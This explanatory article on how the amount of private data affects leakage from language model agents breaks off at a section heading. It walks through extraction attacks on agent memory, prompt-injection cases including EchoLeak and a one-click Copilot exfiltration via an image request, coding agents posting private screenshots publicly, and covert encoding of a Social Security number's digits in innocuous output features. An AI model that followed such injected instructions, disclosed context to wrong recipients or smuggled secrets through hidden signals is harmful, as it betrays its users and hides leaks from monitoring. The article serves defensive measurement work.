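# How the amount of private data available affects leakage from language model agents

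## What does it mean for an agent to leak private data?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, looks things up and takes actions on a user's behalf. It might search a mailbox, read a hospital record, fill in a web form or send a message. Many useful tasks require private data. For example, an agent needs access to a user's email to find the time of a dentist's appointment mentioned there. The agent leaks private data when some of it reaches someone who should not have it.

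Companies are giving agents access to more data, including whole mailboxes, shared drives and months of remembered conversation. Whether an agent with more private data leaks more depends on how leakage is measured, because different measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a thief who gets into a larger mailbox may take more messages but a smaller fraction of the total. To separate these measures, we need to know fairly exactly how a private message gets from storage to a stranger.

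### From the mailbox to the answer

Suppose an assistant has a mailbox of 200 messages, and its owner asks what time Thursday's meeting with the auditors starts. A search component scores every message for its similarity to the question. Other software then combines the top four messages with the question and the developer's standing instructions. The model uses this combined text, called its context, to produce an answer or an action such as a calendar entry. Somebody can then see some part of the result.

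Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, write this path as a chain:

$$\mathcal{S} \xrightarrow{\text{Sel}} z \xrightarrow{\text{Asm}} x \xrightarrow{\text{Exec}} y \xrightarrow{\text{Obs}} o$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the private store of all 200 messages. Selection (Sel) picks out the four messages, $z$, and assembly (Asm) builds the context $x$, which includes them. Execution (Exec) runs the model and any tools it calls, producing $y$. Observation (Obs) gives $o$, the part of $y$ that an outsider can see. The retrieval depth, $k$, is the number of items that selection fetches for one query, so $k = 4$ in the mailbox.

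The output $o$ includes the answer on the screen, but Huang and colleagues also count the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the results a tool returns, lists of supporting evidence and logs of the run. If the assistant books a restaurant and pastes a line from a private message into the "special requests" box, the restaurant receives that line regardless of what the assistant tells its owner afterwards.

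The chain also separates exposure from leakage. The four messages that enter the context are exposed, meaning they can influence what the model produces. They have leaked only if someone who should not have them can recover them from an output channel. A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows the difference. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers noticed in January 2026 that Copilot was picking up mail labeled confidential from their Sent and Drafts folders, despite a policy meant to keep such mail out of its answers. England's National Health Service appears to have had the same bug, but it said that the contents stayed with the people who had written the messages, as TahawulTech reported. Confidential mail entered the context when it should not have, but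 nobody has shown that it reached an outsider.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) illustrates the distinction with numbers close to those of the mailbox. It tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. The agent's memory held 200 past queries with their solutions, and it retrieved the four closest matches to each new query. The attack used 30 queries written to extract the stored ones. These could have brought 120 different records into the context, but many retrievals were repeats, so only 55 different records reached it. The agent revealed 50 of those. The remaining 145 records in memory were safe from this attack because the search component never retrieved them.

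Many real agents search several times during one task. An assistant that searches for the auditors' meeting, finds nothing and tries again with different words may have eight messages in its context by the end.

### How the material gets out

The first route to leakage is what researchers call an extraction attack, in which someone with ordinary access to the system writes queries that make it output private data it has retrieved. The attacker in the health-records experiment was a user of this kind. Such an attacker can see only the system's inputs and outputs, and gains something only if the store contains other people's data. The agents in the experiment met that condition because they kept one memory for all their users. The equivalent for email would be a clinic's front-desk inbox that any patient can question through a chatbot.

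The attack queries had two parts. One identified the stored records as the target, rather than the rest of the context, and the other requested them in a form the agent could output. A shopping agent that only searches and clicks has no obvious way to recite its memory, so the request has to fit those actions. Without the second part, the number of records extracted from a shopping agent fell from 26 to 6. For the health-records agent, it fell only from 50 to 36, because that agent writes code whose results are returned as text anyway. How easily the same kind of memory could be extracted thus depended heavily on the output channel.

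On the second route, the attacker sends an email to the mailbox instead of talking to the agent. Some days later, the owner asks for a summary of recent mail, and the search component fetches the attacker's message along with three others. The message contains instructions to find certain information and send it to the attacker. The software developer Simon Willison named this prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the attack can work because the model receives everything as one run of text and cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions in a document.

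Willison calls the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". According to Willison, an agent with all three is easy to turn against its user. Email access provides the first two, because private messages and an attacker's message arrive in the same inbox. The ability to load an image from a web address can be enough for the third, because the address can carry text to whoever runs the server. In 2025, the security firm Aim Labs found an attack on Copilot that worked from a planted email and needed no click from the victim. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, reports that Microsoft patched the flaw before it became public and that analysts found no sign of anyone using it.

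The trifecta does not specify an amount of private data. One private message is enough to satisfy the first condition, so going from 200 messages to 2,000 changes what an attacker could take but not whether the attack is possible. The private data also doesn't have to come from the store. Willison describes a test by Google DeepMind in which the user had mentioned a passport or social security number in the conversation before the agent opened any email. The test then used a planted email to try to make the agent send the number out.

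In the third route, data leaks without an attacker. For example, the owner asks the assistant to write to her landlord and explain why the rent will be late. Its search returns four messages, including one from her employer about a delayed salary and one from a hospital about a biopsy. The assistant writes a polite, accurate letter that mentions both, disclosing the biopsy to the landlord.

Most people would call that a leak, even though the landlord is a legitimate correspondent and the owner asked for an explanation. The usual account of what went wrong is contextual integrity, an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting it came from, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it goes against those norms. Whether it does depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information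 and the terms on which it is shared. A hospital may send a biopsy result to the patient, and she may tell her sister, but the result does not belong in a letter about rent. Labelling it "private" and never using it would also be wrong, because the same assistant should bring it up when the owner prepares for her next appointment.

*CI-Work* (2026) tests this in office assistants. Each case normally gives the agent eight pieces of information, four that the task needs and four that the recipient should not get. The share of cases in which the agent leaked something sensitive ranged from 15.8% with DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% with Grok-3 (both models date from early 2025). Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally less in messages to outsiders than in messages between colleagues. Agents that shared more of the information the task needed also tended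 to leak more of the sensitive information, with a correlation of about 0.4. A language model, GPT-5.2, both generated the cases and graded the results, so the test's norms partly reflect that model's judgments about what is appropriate to share at work.

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In September 2026 the security company Glow said it had found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, developers had asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots for their reviewers. The agents' command-line tools could not attach images to a private project, so the agents put them in public ones, where anyone could see them. One set showed a utility company's billing records. The count comes from a single firm that sells protection against such leaks,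 but the mechanism is clear, and Glow reproduced it with a toy project.

### One click in Copilot

Reports of leaks often give the amount of data stored, when readers expect the amount stolen. A well-documented case from June 2026 shows how much these amounts can differ.

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security firm Varonis, describes a flaw in the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. An attacker could put instructions for Copilot inside a link to a genuine Microsoft address. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions as though the employee had typed them. The result then left the company inside a request for an image, before Microsoft's filter had finished cleaning up the answer. This is a variant of prompt injection in which the instructions are in the link and the attacker plants nothing in the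 mailbox.

Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so it could reach whatever the employee could open: email, calendar entries, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. Varonis says an attacker might have found data there such as salary information and acquisition plans.

Varonis demonstrated the theft of one email's subject line. This matters because services often put login codes there, and a single code can open an account. An attacker could presumably have asked for other data too. The exposure of the salaries and the acquisition plans is inferred from Copilot's permissions, and no one observed them being leaked. Varonis gives no figure for how much text one click could leak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. There was no public evidence of attackers using it when the news came out, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches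 Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026).

In this case, the private store was all of an employee's work data, the exposure was whatever the search returned, and the demonstrated leakage was one line. The case does not show whether a larger mailbox would have made the leak worse. A larger mailbox would have provided more titles to choose from, but it would not obviously have made the click more likely to work.

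### What "more data" can mean

One way to enlarge the mailbox in the earlier example is to add messages. If it holds 2,000 instead of 200 and the agent still fetches four per query, the model has no more messages to read than before. The four come from a larger set, but thirty queries still retrieve at most 120 messages.

Raising the retrieval depth is a different change. If the assistant fetches forty messages per question instead of four, each query exposes ten times as many messages, and the model has to find what it needs in a much longer context. The messages could also get longer, from one-line notes to ten-page contracts, while the store still holds 200 and the assistant still fetches four.

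The mailbox could also stay the same in all these respects but hold more facts about one person, such as her address, employer and diagnosis. Leaking thirty facts about one patient can do harm that leaking one fact about each of thirty patients would not, because the facts together may identify her.

Experiments on leakage mostly vary one of these at a time, and not always the same one. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* varies two of them separately. It grows the store from 50 records to 500 at a fixed retrieval depth, then raises the depth from one record to five with the store fixed at 200. *CI-Work*, in its standard form, gives the agent the same eight entries in every case, so its headline figures do not measure the effect of amount in either sense. A study that grows the store while $k$ stays fixed cannot show whether a model loses track of items in a long context, because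 the context never gets long. If a study instead puts everything straight into the context, it has no selection stage and will miss any protection that comes from a record never being fetched. The two kinds of study measure different effects, so an average of their results would not be meaningful.

Several factors can change at once in a deployed system. When a company connects its shared drive to an assistant, the assistant gets access to more items, longer items and more facts about each employee, and the company may well raise the retrieval depth to handle the extra data. Estimating the overall effect on leakage then requires combining experimental results for each factor, and it is an open question whether the effects simply add.

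The amount of leakage measured also depends on what counts as an item. Huang and colleagues count a stored record, a document identifier, a snippet of text or a single field as an item, depending on the system under test. Suppose an agent reveals only the phone number from a patient's intake form with, say, thirty fields. It has leaked the only item if the unit is the document, but one of thirty if the unit is the field.

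## How is leakage measured?

Most measures of leakage are counts of items or fractions calculated from those counts. Huang and colleagues use five such measures. They took the definitions from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, which applied them to stored records, and extended them to items of any kind.

### Five measures

Suppose an attacker sends $n$ queries, and the agent retrieves $k$ items for each one. Let $U_j$ be the set of items the agent retrieves for query $j$, and $V_j$ the set of items the attacker can recover from the output. Two of the measures count distinct items over the whole attack:

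$$\mathrm{RN} = \left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{n} U_j\right| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{EN} = \left|\bigcup_{j=1}^{n} V_j\right|$$

The retrieved number (RN) measures exposure, and the extracted number (EN) is the number of items leaked. An item that turns up in several queries counts only once.

Extraction efficiency, EE, compares the leaked count with the size of the attack:

$$\mathrm{EE} = \frac{\mathrm{EN}}{n \times k}$$

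The denominator is the number of retrieval slots, which is the largest number of different items the attack could have brought into the context.

The remaining two measures look at each query separately:

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[U_j \subseteq V_j] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AER} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[|V_j| > 0]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. So CER is the fraction of queries in which every retrieved item leaked (the complete-leak rate), and AER is the fraction in which at least one item leaked (the any-leak rate).

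The attack on the health-records agent had 120 retrieval slots and extracted 50 records, so its EE was 0.42. CER and AER were both 0.83 because 25 of the 30 queries revealed everything they retrieved and the other five revealed nothing. For the shopping agent, removing the part of the query that fitted the request to the agent's actions lowered AER only from 0.90 to 0.70, but lowered CER from 0.87 to 0.17. AER alone would understate the effect of this change, which cut the leaked count by more than three quarters.

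None of the five measures divides by the size of the store. If the store holds $m$ items, the leaked share of the store is EN/$m$, which equals EE × $nk/m$.

### A worked example

In this example, an attacker sends three queries to a mailbox of ten numbered messages, and each query retrieves two messages. The attacker then repeats the attack after the mailbox has grown to 40 messages. The results below are invented to show how the measures differ.

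| Query | Retrieved from 10 | Leaked | Retrieved from 40 | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 11 | 1, 11 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 12, 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | none | 3, 14 | 14 |

In the small mailbox, the agent retrieves four different messages and leaks two of them. The second query adds nothing new but still counts as a complete leak. In the large mailbox, the same queries return closer matches from among the new messages, so their results overlap less.

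| Measure | 10 messages | 40 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved number (RN) | 4 | 6 |
| Leaked count (EN) | 2 | 4 |
| Extraction efficiency (EE) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Complete-leak rate (CER) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Any-leak rate (AER) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Leaked share of the store | 2/10 = 20% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Leaked share of retrieved messages | 2/4 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% |

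The attacker gets twice as many messages, but they make up half as large a share of the mailbox. The attacker is now certain to get at least some private data, though complete leaks are rarer.

Most of these changes could have gone the other way. If all three queries had matched the same two new messages, RN would have fallen to two and EN could have been at most two. But the maximum share of the store that can leak must fall as the store grows, because three queries with two slots each can extract at most six messages, which is 60% of the small mailbox and 15% of the large one.

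EE has no ceiling that falls as the store grows, because its denominator is fixed. It can therefore rise while the share of the store that leaks falls, which misleads readers who confuse the two. When Huang and colleagues doubled the memory of a health-records agent from 100 records to 200, EE rose from 0.375 to 0.458, while the leaked share fell from 45% to 27.5%.

Comparing EE between systems is also risky. In a test with five documents, 30 queries and two slots per query, the highest possible EE was 5/60, or 0.083. Agents built on two of the models reached that value, which means they leaked all five documents. Their EE was still less than a fifth of that of the health-records agent, which had leaked about a quarter of its store.

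### Other names for the same things

Other benchmarks use similar measures under different names. *CI-Work* has no attacker, so each trial is an office task instead of an attack query. Its violation rate is the any-leak rate over those tasks, and its leakage rate is the leaked share of the sensitive entries in the context. It also reports a conveyance rate, the share of the necessary information that the agent passed on. Huang and colleagues do not measure this, since an extraction attacker does not care whether the agent does its job. *SwarmLeak* (2026), which compares teams of attacking agents with single attackers, counts the protected fields in a record.

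| Quantity | Huang and colleagues | *CI-Work* | *SwarmLeak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | RN (a count) | – | sensitive-data access rate |
| Leaked count | EN | – | – |
| Leaked share | EN/RN, from the two counts | leakage rate | fractional leakage rate |
| Any-leak rate | AER | violation rate | any-field leakage rate |
| Complete-leak rate | CER | – | – |
| Useful information passed on | – | conveyance rate | – |

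So "leakage rate" can mean the share of items that leaked or the share of trials with a leak, depending on the paper.

The choice of denominator can change a result even more than the choice of name. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports leakage from each source, such as a mailbox, to each destination, as a share of the cases in which the agent read from that source and the task involved writing to that destination. Suppose an agent opens a medical folder in 20 of 1,000 tasks and leaks from it in ten. A denominator like this counts only the 20 tasks and gives a leakage rate of 50%, while dividing by all 1,000 gives 1%. The first figure is more useful for judging how carefully the agent treats medical files, and the second for estimating how many leaks to expect.

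### What the counts miss

All these measures depend on a person or program recognizing a leak in the output. Huang and colleagues used a program that puts items into a standard form and then looks for exact matches. To check it, they labelled 200 outputs from their experiments by hand. The program found a match in 88 outputs, all of which were fully informative. It found no match in the other 112, but 12 of those gave away something an attacker could use. The program therefore missed 12 of the 100 outputs that leaked.

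All 12 were partial leaks. In the one that Huang and colleagues print, the agent had retrieved two secrets, one of which was a sentence containing the approval phrase for a wire transfer. It output only the phrase, which matched neither secret as stored. Exact matching would have caught the leak if the phrase, rather than the sentence around it, had counted as the item.

In two other printed examples, the hand label was "complete" even though the agent revealed only one of the two secrets it had retrieved. The 44% of outputs with that label is therefore not comparable with a CER, which requires the agent to reveal both.

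Refusals can also make an agent seem more careful than it is. An agent that refuses 80 of 100 tasks and leaks in 15 of the other 20 has a leakage rate of 15%, the same as an agent that attempts all 100 and leaks in 15, but it leaks in 75% of the tasks it attempts. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, separates the two cases by also reporting leakage among only the tasks an agent engages with. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so rarely that its two rates were almost equal, at 13.7% and 14.0%, whereas GPT-5.4's fairly low rate came mainly from refusals. In studies that vary the amount of data, if a longer context makes an agent refuse or fail more often, its measured leakage will drop even if it has become no more careful.

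A model that leaks nothing in testing may still leak occasionally. One model in *SwarmLeak* leaked nothing in 336 runs. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is $(1-p)^{336}$. This is above 5% for any $p$ below about 0.9%, so the result is compatible with a leak rate of nearly 1%. At a leak rate of 1%, an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of causing at least one leak.

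A leak rate means little without the number of attempts in each trial. In one of Huang and colleagues' document tests, allowing two retries per query instead of one raised the complete-leak rate from 0.21 to 0.36.

### Secrets in ordinary output

The measures so far require the secret, or something with the same meaning, to appear in the output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker can learn when neither appears.

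One study gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, then tested them with ordinary requests, such as for lists of random numbers, recipes and quizzes. As a check, it also included 160 direct requests for the secret. The models refused all of them, so a test made up only of direct requests would have measured zero leakage for all eight.

The ordinary outputs gave the numbers away anyway. The proposed explanation is that a model that has to protect the number 47 avoids writing 47. Ask it for enough random two-digit numbers, and 47 will turn up less often than it should. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression, and measure it as

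$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the model writes the secret among the $N$-digit numbers it produces, and $10^{-N}$ is how often it would do so by chance. A value of 1 means that the model never writes it.

In the basic version of an attack that exploits this, the attacker gives the public model 1,000 random secrets, collects ten replies for each combination of secret and request type, and trains a small language model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the replies. The attacker can then use the decoder on replies from someone else's assistant, if that assistant runs on the same public model.

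With two-digit secrets, the best decoders were right every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models from early 2026. With four digits, they were right 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. With eight digits, the best result was for Gemini, with 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less, and with four or more digits the attack did little or no better than chance on them.

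These are best-case results for the attacker, who picks the most revealing type of request and the best decoder for each model. Requests for lists of random numbers worked best, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. The perfect scores are also partly due to the small number of possible secrets, because every two-digit secret in the test had appeared in training. That is realistic for two-digit secrets, since an attacker can try all 100 values in advance, but it does not carry over to longer ones. Almost none of the four-digit test secrets had appeared in training. The attacker must also know how long the secret is. Preparing the strongest four-digit attack on Opus would cost about $5,000 in usage fees, but the attacker pays this only once and can then use the decoder against any user of the model.

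There is fairly good evidence that suppression causes the leakage. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although this mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models. The wording of the confidentiality instruction also affected leakage from Opus. The decoder got 64% of digits right with a long, formal policy and only 5%, which is below chance, with a single casual line. Telling a model more forcefully to keep a secret can thus make the secret easier to recover. Gemini leaked heavily under every wording.

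Fairoze and colleagues also tried adding other numbers to the context. The decoder recovered the protected number, but its guesses at the others were no better than chance. For Opus, recovery of a two-digit secret was 38% with three other numbers in the context and 35% with six spread through a prose biography. It fell to 3% when the secret was also just one line in a memory file. For Gemini, the same combination made no clear difference. So, at least with this little material, the amount mattered less than whether the model treated the number as something to protect.

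A larger test used up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of personal memories, with a nine-digit US Social Security number near the top. The attacker used a prompt injection to make the agent encode each digit in a harmless-looking feature of its reply that the attacker could count. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote out the number itself in 69 of the 70 trials. Gemini never did, so a program searching its replies for the number would have reported no leaks.

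The longer context affected the two models differently. In trials where the attacker had already obtained the first digit, it got the rest from Opus 92% of the time with up to 16,000 tokens of context, but 57% of the time with 64,000 or more. For Gemini, the rate rose from 41% to 53%. Each group had only about 30 trials, so Gemini's rise could easily be chance, but the fall for Opus is less likely to be.

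### Can a judge spot it?

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an output leaks. Fairoze and colleagues compared such a judge with a trained decoder on a more natural kind of secret, facts that an assistant remembers about its user. They put random selections from a set of 15 such memories into Opus's context, asked it to do routine writing tasks, and tried to tell from its output which memories had been present.

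The judge, DeepSeek-R1, identified 8.2% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of absent memories as present. The decoder identified 14.0% of the present memories at the same false-alarm rate. In one example, Opus wrote an email about changes in the user's productivity. The decoder detected that the context included a memory of reading two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned them.

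Many of the memories may have left no trace in the output, so the judge did not necessarily miss 92% of leaks. It is also debatable whether detecting a memory counts as leaking it. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a memory that visibly shapes an unrelated email has already left its proper setting. But this attacker has to suspect a particular memory in advance and train a decoder to look for it, which is much harder than reading it in the output. The test also covered only one user profile. I expect a judge to be better at spotting plain disclosures, which make up most of what the agent benchmarks count.

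### Bits

Counting items is too crude for signals this faint. A finer unit is the bit, which information theory defines as the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A two-digit secret has 100 possible values, so someone who knows nothing about it has $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits of uncertainty.

Fairoze and colleagues report how much uncertainty remains after the decoder is given the output. In the best case for the attacker, it was 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 for Opus. For GPT-5.4 nano it was 6.62, almost as much as before the decoder was given the output. Opus's figure is compatible with its perfect score for guessing, because a decoder can rank the right number first every time and still give it only moderate probability.

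Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a measure of how quickly a secret gets out. Let $T$ be what the attacker wants to know and $Z$ what the attacker sees in one reply. The leakage per query is the mutual information between them:

$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z,t)}{p(z)\,p(t)}\right]$$

This is zero when the reply has no connection with the secret, and grows as the reply narrows the secret down. If the secret has $K$ equally likely values and the attacker will accept a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the number of queries needed is at least

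$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

A four-digit PIN has $K = 10{,}000$ possible values. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of error needs at least 122 queries to learn it if each reply leaks a tenth of a bit. If each reply leaks a whole bit, 13 queries might be enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I(Z;T)$, which they present as a lower limit on the number of queries needed for any kind of secret. It cannot be right in general, because a reply that directly states the answer to a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and makes a single query enough, while the formula gives seven queries for a 1% error. It works better as a rule of thumb when each reply is weak evidence.

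Their experiments on seven models support the basic relationship. Attackers who adapted to each reply needed about half as many queries when the leakage per query doubled. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they could also see the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a few dozen when they could read its full reasoning. The attacks aimed to extract developers' hidden instructions, produce harmful answers or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. None of them targeted an agent's private store, so the query counts may not carry over, but the results suggest that showing outsiders more of how an agent produces its answers lets them attack it with far fewer queries.

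Measuring leakage in bits avoids having to decide what counts as an item, but it treats all bits as equally important. Whether somebody is pregnant is at most one bit, and so is the first binary digit of a random password, even though the pregnancy is usually more sensitive.

### With and without the private text

Another approach is to remove the private text and see how the model's output changes. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, call their version context influence. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. For a token $y_t$, the influence of a passage $D_i$ in the context $D$ is

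$$\tau = \left|\log p(y_t \mid D, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid D \setminus D_i, x, y_{<t})\right|$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Adding up the values for all the tokens gives the influence on the whole answer.

In the earlier example, an assistant mentioned a biopsy in a letter to a landlord. Suppose the model gives "biopsy" a probability of 0.2 as the next word when the hospital's message is in the context, and 0.002 when it isn't. The influence of the message on that word is the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.002, or about 4.6. If the message raises the probability of "rent" from 0.45 to 0.5, its influence on that word is about 0.1.

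Context influence is based partly on differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor. Context influence gives no such guarantee because it measures the change in probability for only one context and one answer, and another answer might reveal more.

The main advantage of context influence over text matching is that it separates what the model took from the context from what it had already learned in training. Flemings and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size, OPT and GPT-Neo, which answered questions using summaries of medical papers. GPT-Neo's training data included such summaries, and OPT's did not. Out of 1,000 answers from each model, 54 of GPT-Neo's and 47 of OPT's copied at least half their text from the context, so GPT-Neo leaked slightly more by this count. But GPT-Neo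 leaked less when measured by context influence, with an average of 39 against 46 for OPT, presumably because it relied partly on its training. This distinction probably matters less for an agent with access to a mailbox, since few private emails should be in a model's training data.

Context influence has two larger drawbacks as a measure for agents. It requires the model's full output probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not generally provide. It also does not measure whether a flow of information was appropriate. If an assistant correctly tells its owner when a dentist's appointment is, the dentist's email will show high influence, even though the owner wants the assistant to use it.

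Flemings and colleagues also used the measure to study the amount of text in the context. For a version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, influence rose as they raised the context limit from 32 tokens to 256, then stayed roughly level up to 2,048. Summaries of medical papers usually run to a few hundred words, so the higher limits may have added little or no text, and the plateau may not show that extra private text stops mattering.

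## Does a larger private store let an attacker take more?

An attacker with a fixed number of queries usually extracts more records from a larger store, but the number grows much more slowly than the store. In the most detailed experiment, making the store ten times larger roughly doubled the number of records that leaked, so the share that leaked fell steeply. Simple arithmetic about retrieval explains much of this pattern. The wording of the attacker's queries and the rule the system uses to match them to records can affect the number of leaked records as much as the store's size does.

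### Two agents and their memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* reports that experiment, which tested the health-records and shopping agents described earlier. Both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

For each new request, the agents use the most similar past requests in memory as worked examples. The past requests are the private part, because a clinician's question about treating a patient reveals something about that patient's health. The attacker tries to recover as many different requests as possible.

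The researchers filled the memories with random requests from two existing datasets, one of questions about intensive-care records and one of shopping requests. They had GPT-4 write 30 attack queries for each agent. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker knows only what the agent is for, so the queries ask for the same thing in different words. The researchers tried each query up to three times, stopping once the agent revealed everything it had retrieved, so the results describe a fairly persistent attacker.

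To study the effect of memory size, they built memories of 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 records, each containing all the records in the smaller ones. The health agent always retrieved four records per query and the shopping agent three, so the context did not grow with the memory.

The researchers also varied the rule for deciding which stored requests are most similar to a new one. The health agent normally uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This depends on spelling and length, not on meaning. The shopping agent normally uses cosine similarity. A small embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search component compares the lists. The researchers tested both rules on both agents, using three embedding models (MiniLM, MPNet and RoBERTa) for cosine similarity.

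### From 50 records to 500

The table gives the number of different records that 30 basic queries extracted from memories of each size.

| Agent and search rule | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, edit distance | 31 | 43 | 50 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| Health, MiniLM | 14 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 24 |
| Health, MPNet | 13 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Health, RoBERTa | 18 | 21 | 27 | 29 | 34 | 36 |
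| Shopping, edit distance | 23 | 36 | 46 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Shopping, MiniLM | 18 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| Shopping, MPNet | 15 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Shopping, RoBERTa | 22 | 30 | 26 | 19 | 20 | 24 |

With its normal search rule, the health agent leaked 31 records from a store of 50 and 59 from a store of 500. The count nearly doubled, but the share of records leaked fell from 62% to 12%. For the shopping agent, which normally uses MiniLM, the count rose from 18 to 34 and the share fell from 36% to 7%. In all eight rows, the count was higher with 500 records than with 50, and the share fell with each increase in store size.

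The paper concludes that a larger memory carries a higher risk. An attacker does get more records from a larger memory, and that number is probably what matters most to a hospital that has to notify the affected patients. For a patient with one record in the memory, the share of records leaked is more relevant, because it is the average chance that a record leaks. That chance was about one-fifth as high in the largest memory as in the smallest.

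The count fell at some point in five of the eight rows as the memory grew. The clearest exception to the upward trend is the shopping agent with RoBERTa, where the count rose from 22 to 30 when the memory grew to 100 records, then fell to 19 at 300 and recovered only to 24 at 500.

Adding records can reduce the number that leak, because each query returns only the top few matches and a new record can push an old one out. Suppose ten attack queries each return a different record as their third-best match. If the owner adds one record that resembles all ten queries more closely than those matches do, it can replace all of them, and the attacker gets one record instead of ten. The paper gives a similar explanation, that growth changes the mix of stored requests and so affects what the search returns.

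The paper reports how many records the search component retrieved for the 200-record memory, but not for the other sizes. At those sizes, a fall in the number of leaked records could also mean that the agent revealed less of what it had retrieved. Small differences in the table, such as the rise from 50 to 51, may be noise, because each figure comes from one selection of records and one set of queries. The overall pattern, however, is consistent across the rows.

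### How much of this is arithmetic?

The attack on the health agent made 30 queries, each retrieving up to four records, so it could have extracted at most 120 different records. In general, an attack with $n$ queries that each retrieve up to $k$ records can extract at most $n \times k$ different records, or the whole store if that is smaller. An attack limited to 120 records could in principle extract everything from a store of 50 or 100, but at most 60% of a store of 200 and 24% of a store of 500.

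Reaching the ceiling requires every query to return new records, which is unlikely in practice. A useful comparison, which is not in the paper, is to calculate how many different records the attack would reach if each query returned $k$ records at random from a store of $m$. The chance that one query misses a particular record is $1 - k/m$. The chance that all $n$ queries miss it is $(1 - k/m)^n$, so the expected number of different records retrieved is

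$$m\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)^n\right)$$

The next table applies this formula to the health agent, with $n = 30$ and $k = 4$.

| Records in memory | Ceiling | Expected with random retrieval | Actually extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 46 | 31 |
| 100 | 100 | 71 | 43 |
| 200 | 120 | 91 | 50 |
| 300 | 120 | 99 | 51 |
| 400 | 120 | 104 | 58 |
| 500 | 120 | 107 | 59 |

If queries retrieved records at random, they would reach 2.3 times as many different records in the largest memory (500 records) as in the smallest (50), because they would often return the same records again in the smallest memory and rarely in the largest. The actual increase was 1.9 times. Fewer repeats can therefore roughly account for the increase, without assuming that the model protects its records less well when it has more of them.

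The formula also suggests that the growth would soon level off. Going from 50 records to 500 adds 61 to the expected number, but going from 500 to 5,000 would add only about 12, because the expected number is already close to its ceiling of 120.

The attack extracted only 51% to 67% of the number of records expected from random retrieval. According to the paper's figures for the memory of 200 records, random retrieval would have reached 91, but the attack retrieved 55 and the agent revealed 50. Of the 41 missing records, 36 never reached the context and five reached it but were not revealed.

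Repeated retrievals therefore caused most of the shortfall. Nearly half of the 55 records came up more than once, and at least one came up for 11 of the 30 queries. According to the formula, 16 random queries would have reached as many records as these 30 did. The overlap was worse for the shopping agent, where at least one record came up 13 times. That attack reached only 27 records with 90 slots, as many as about ten random queries would have reached.

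### More queries and better ones

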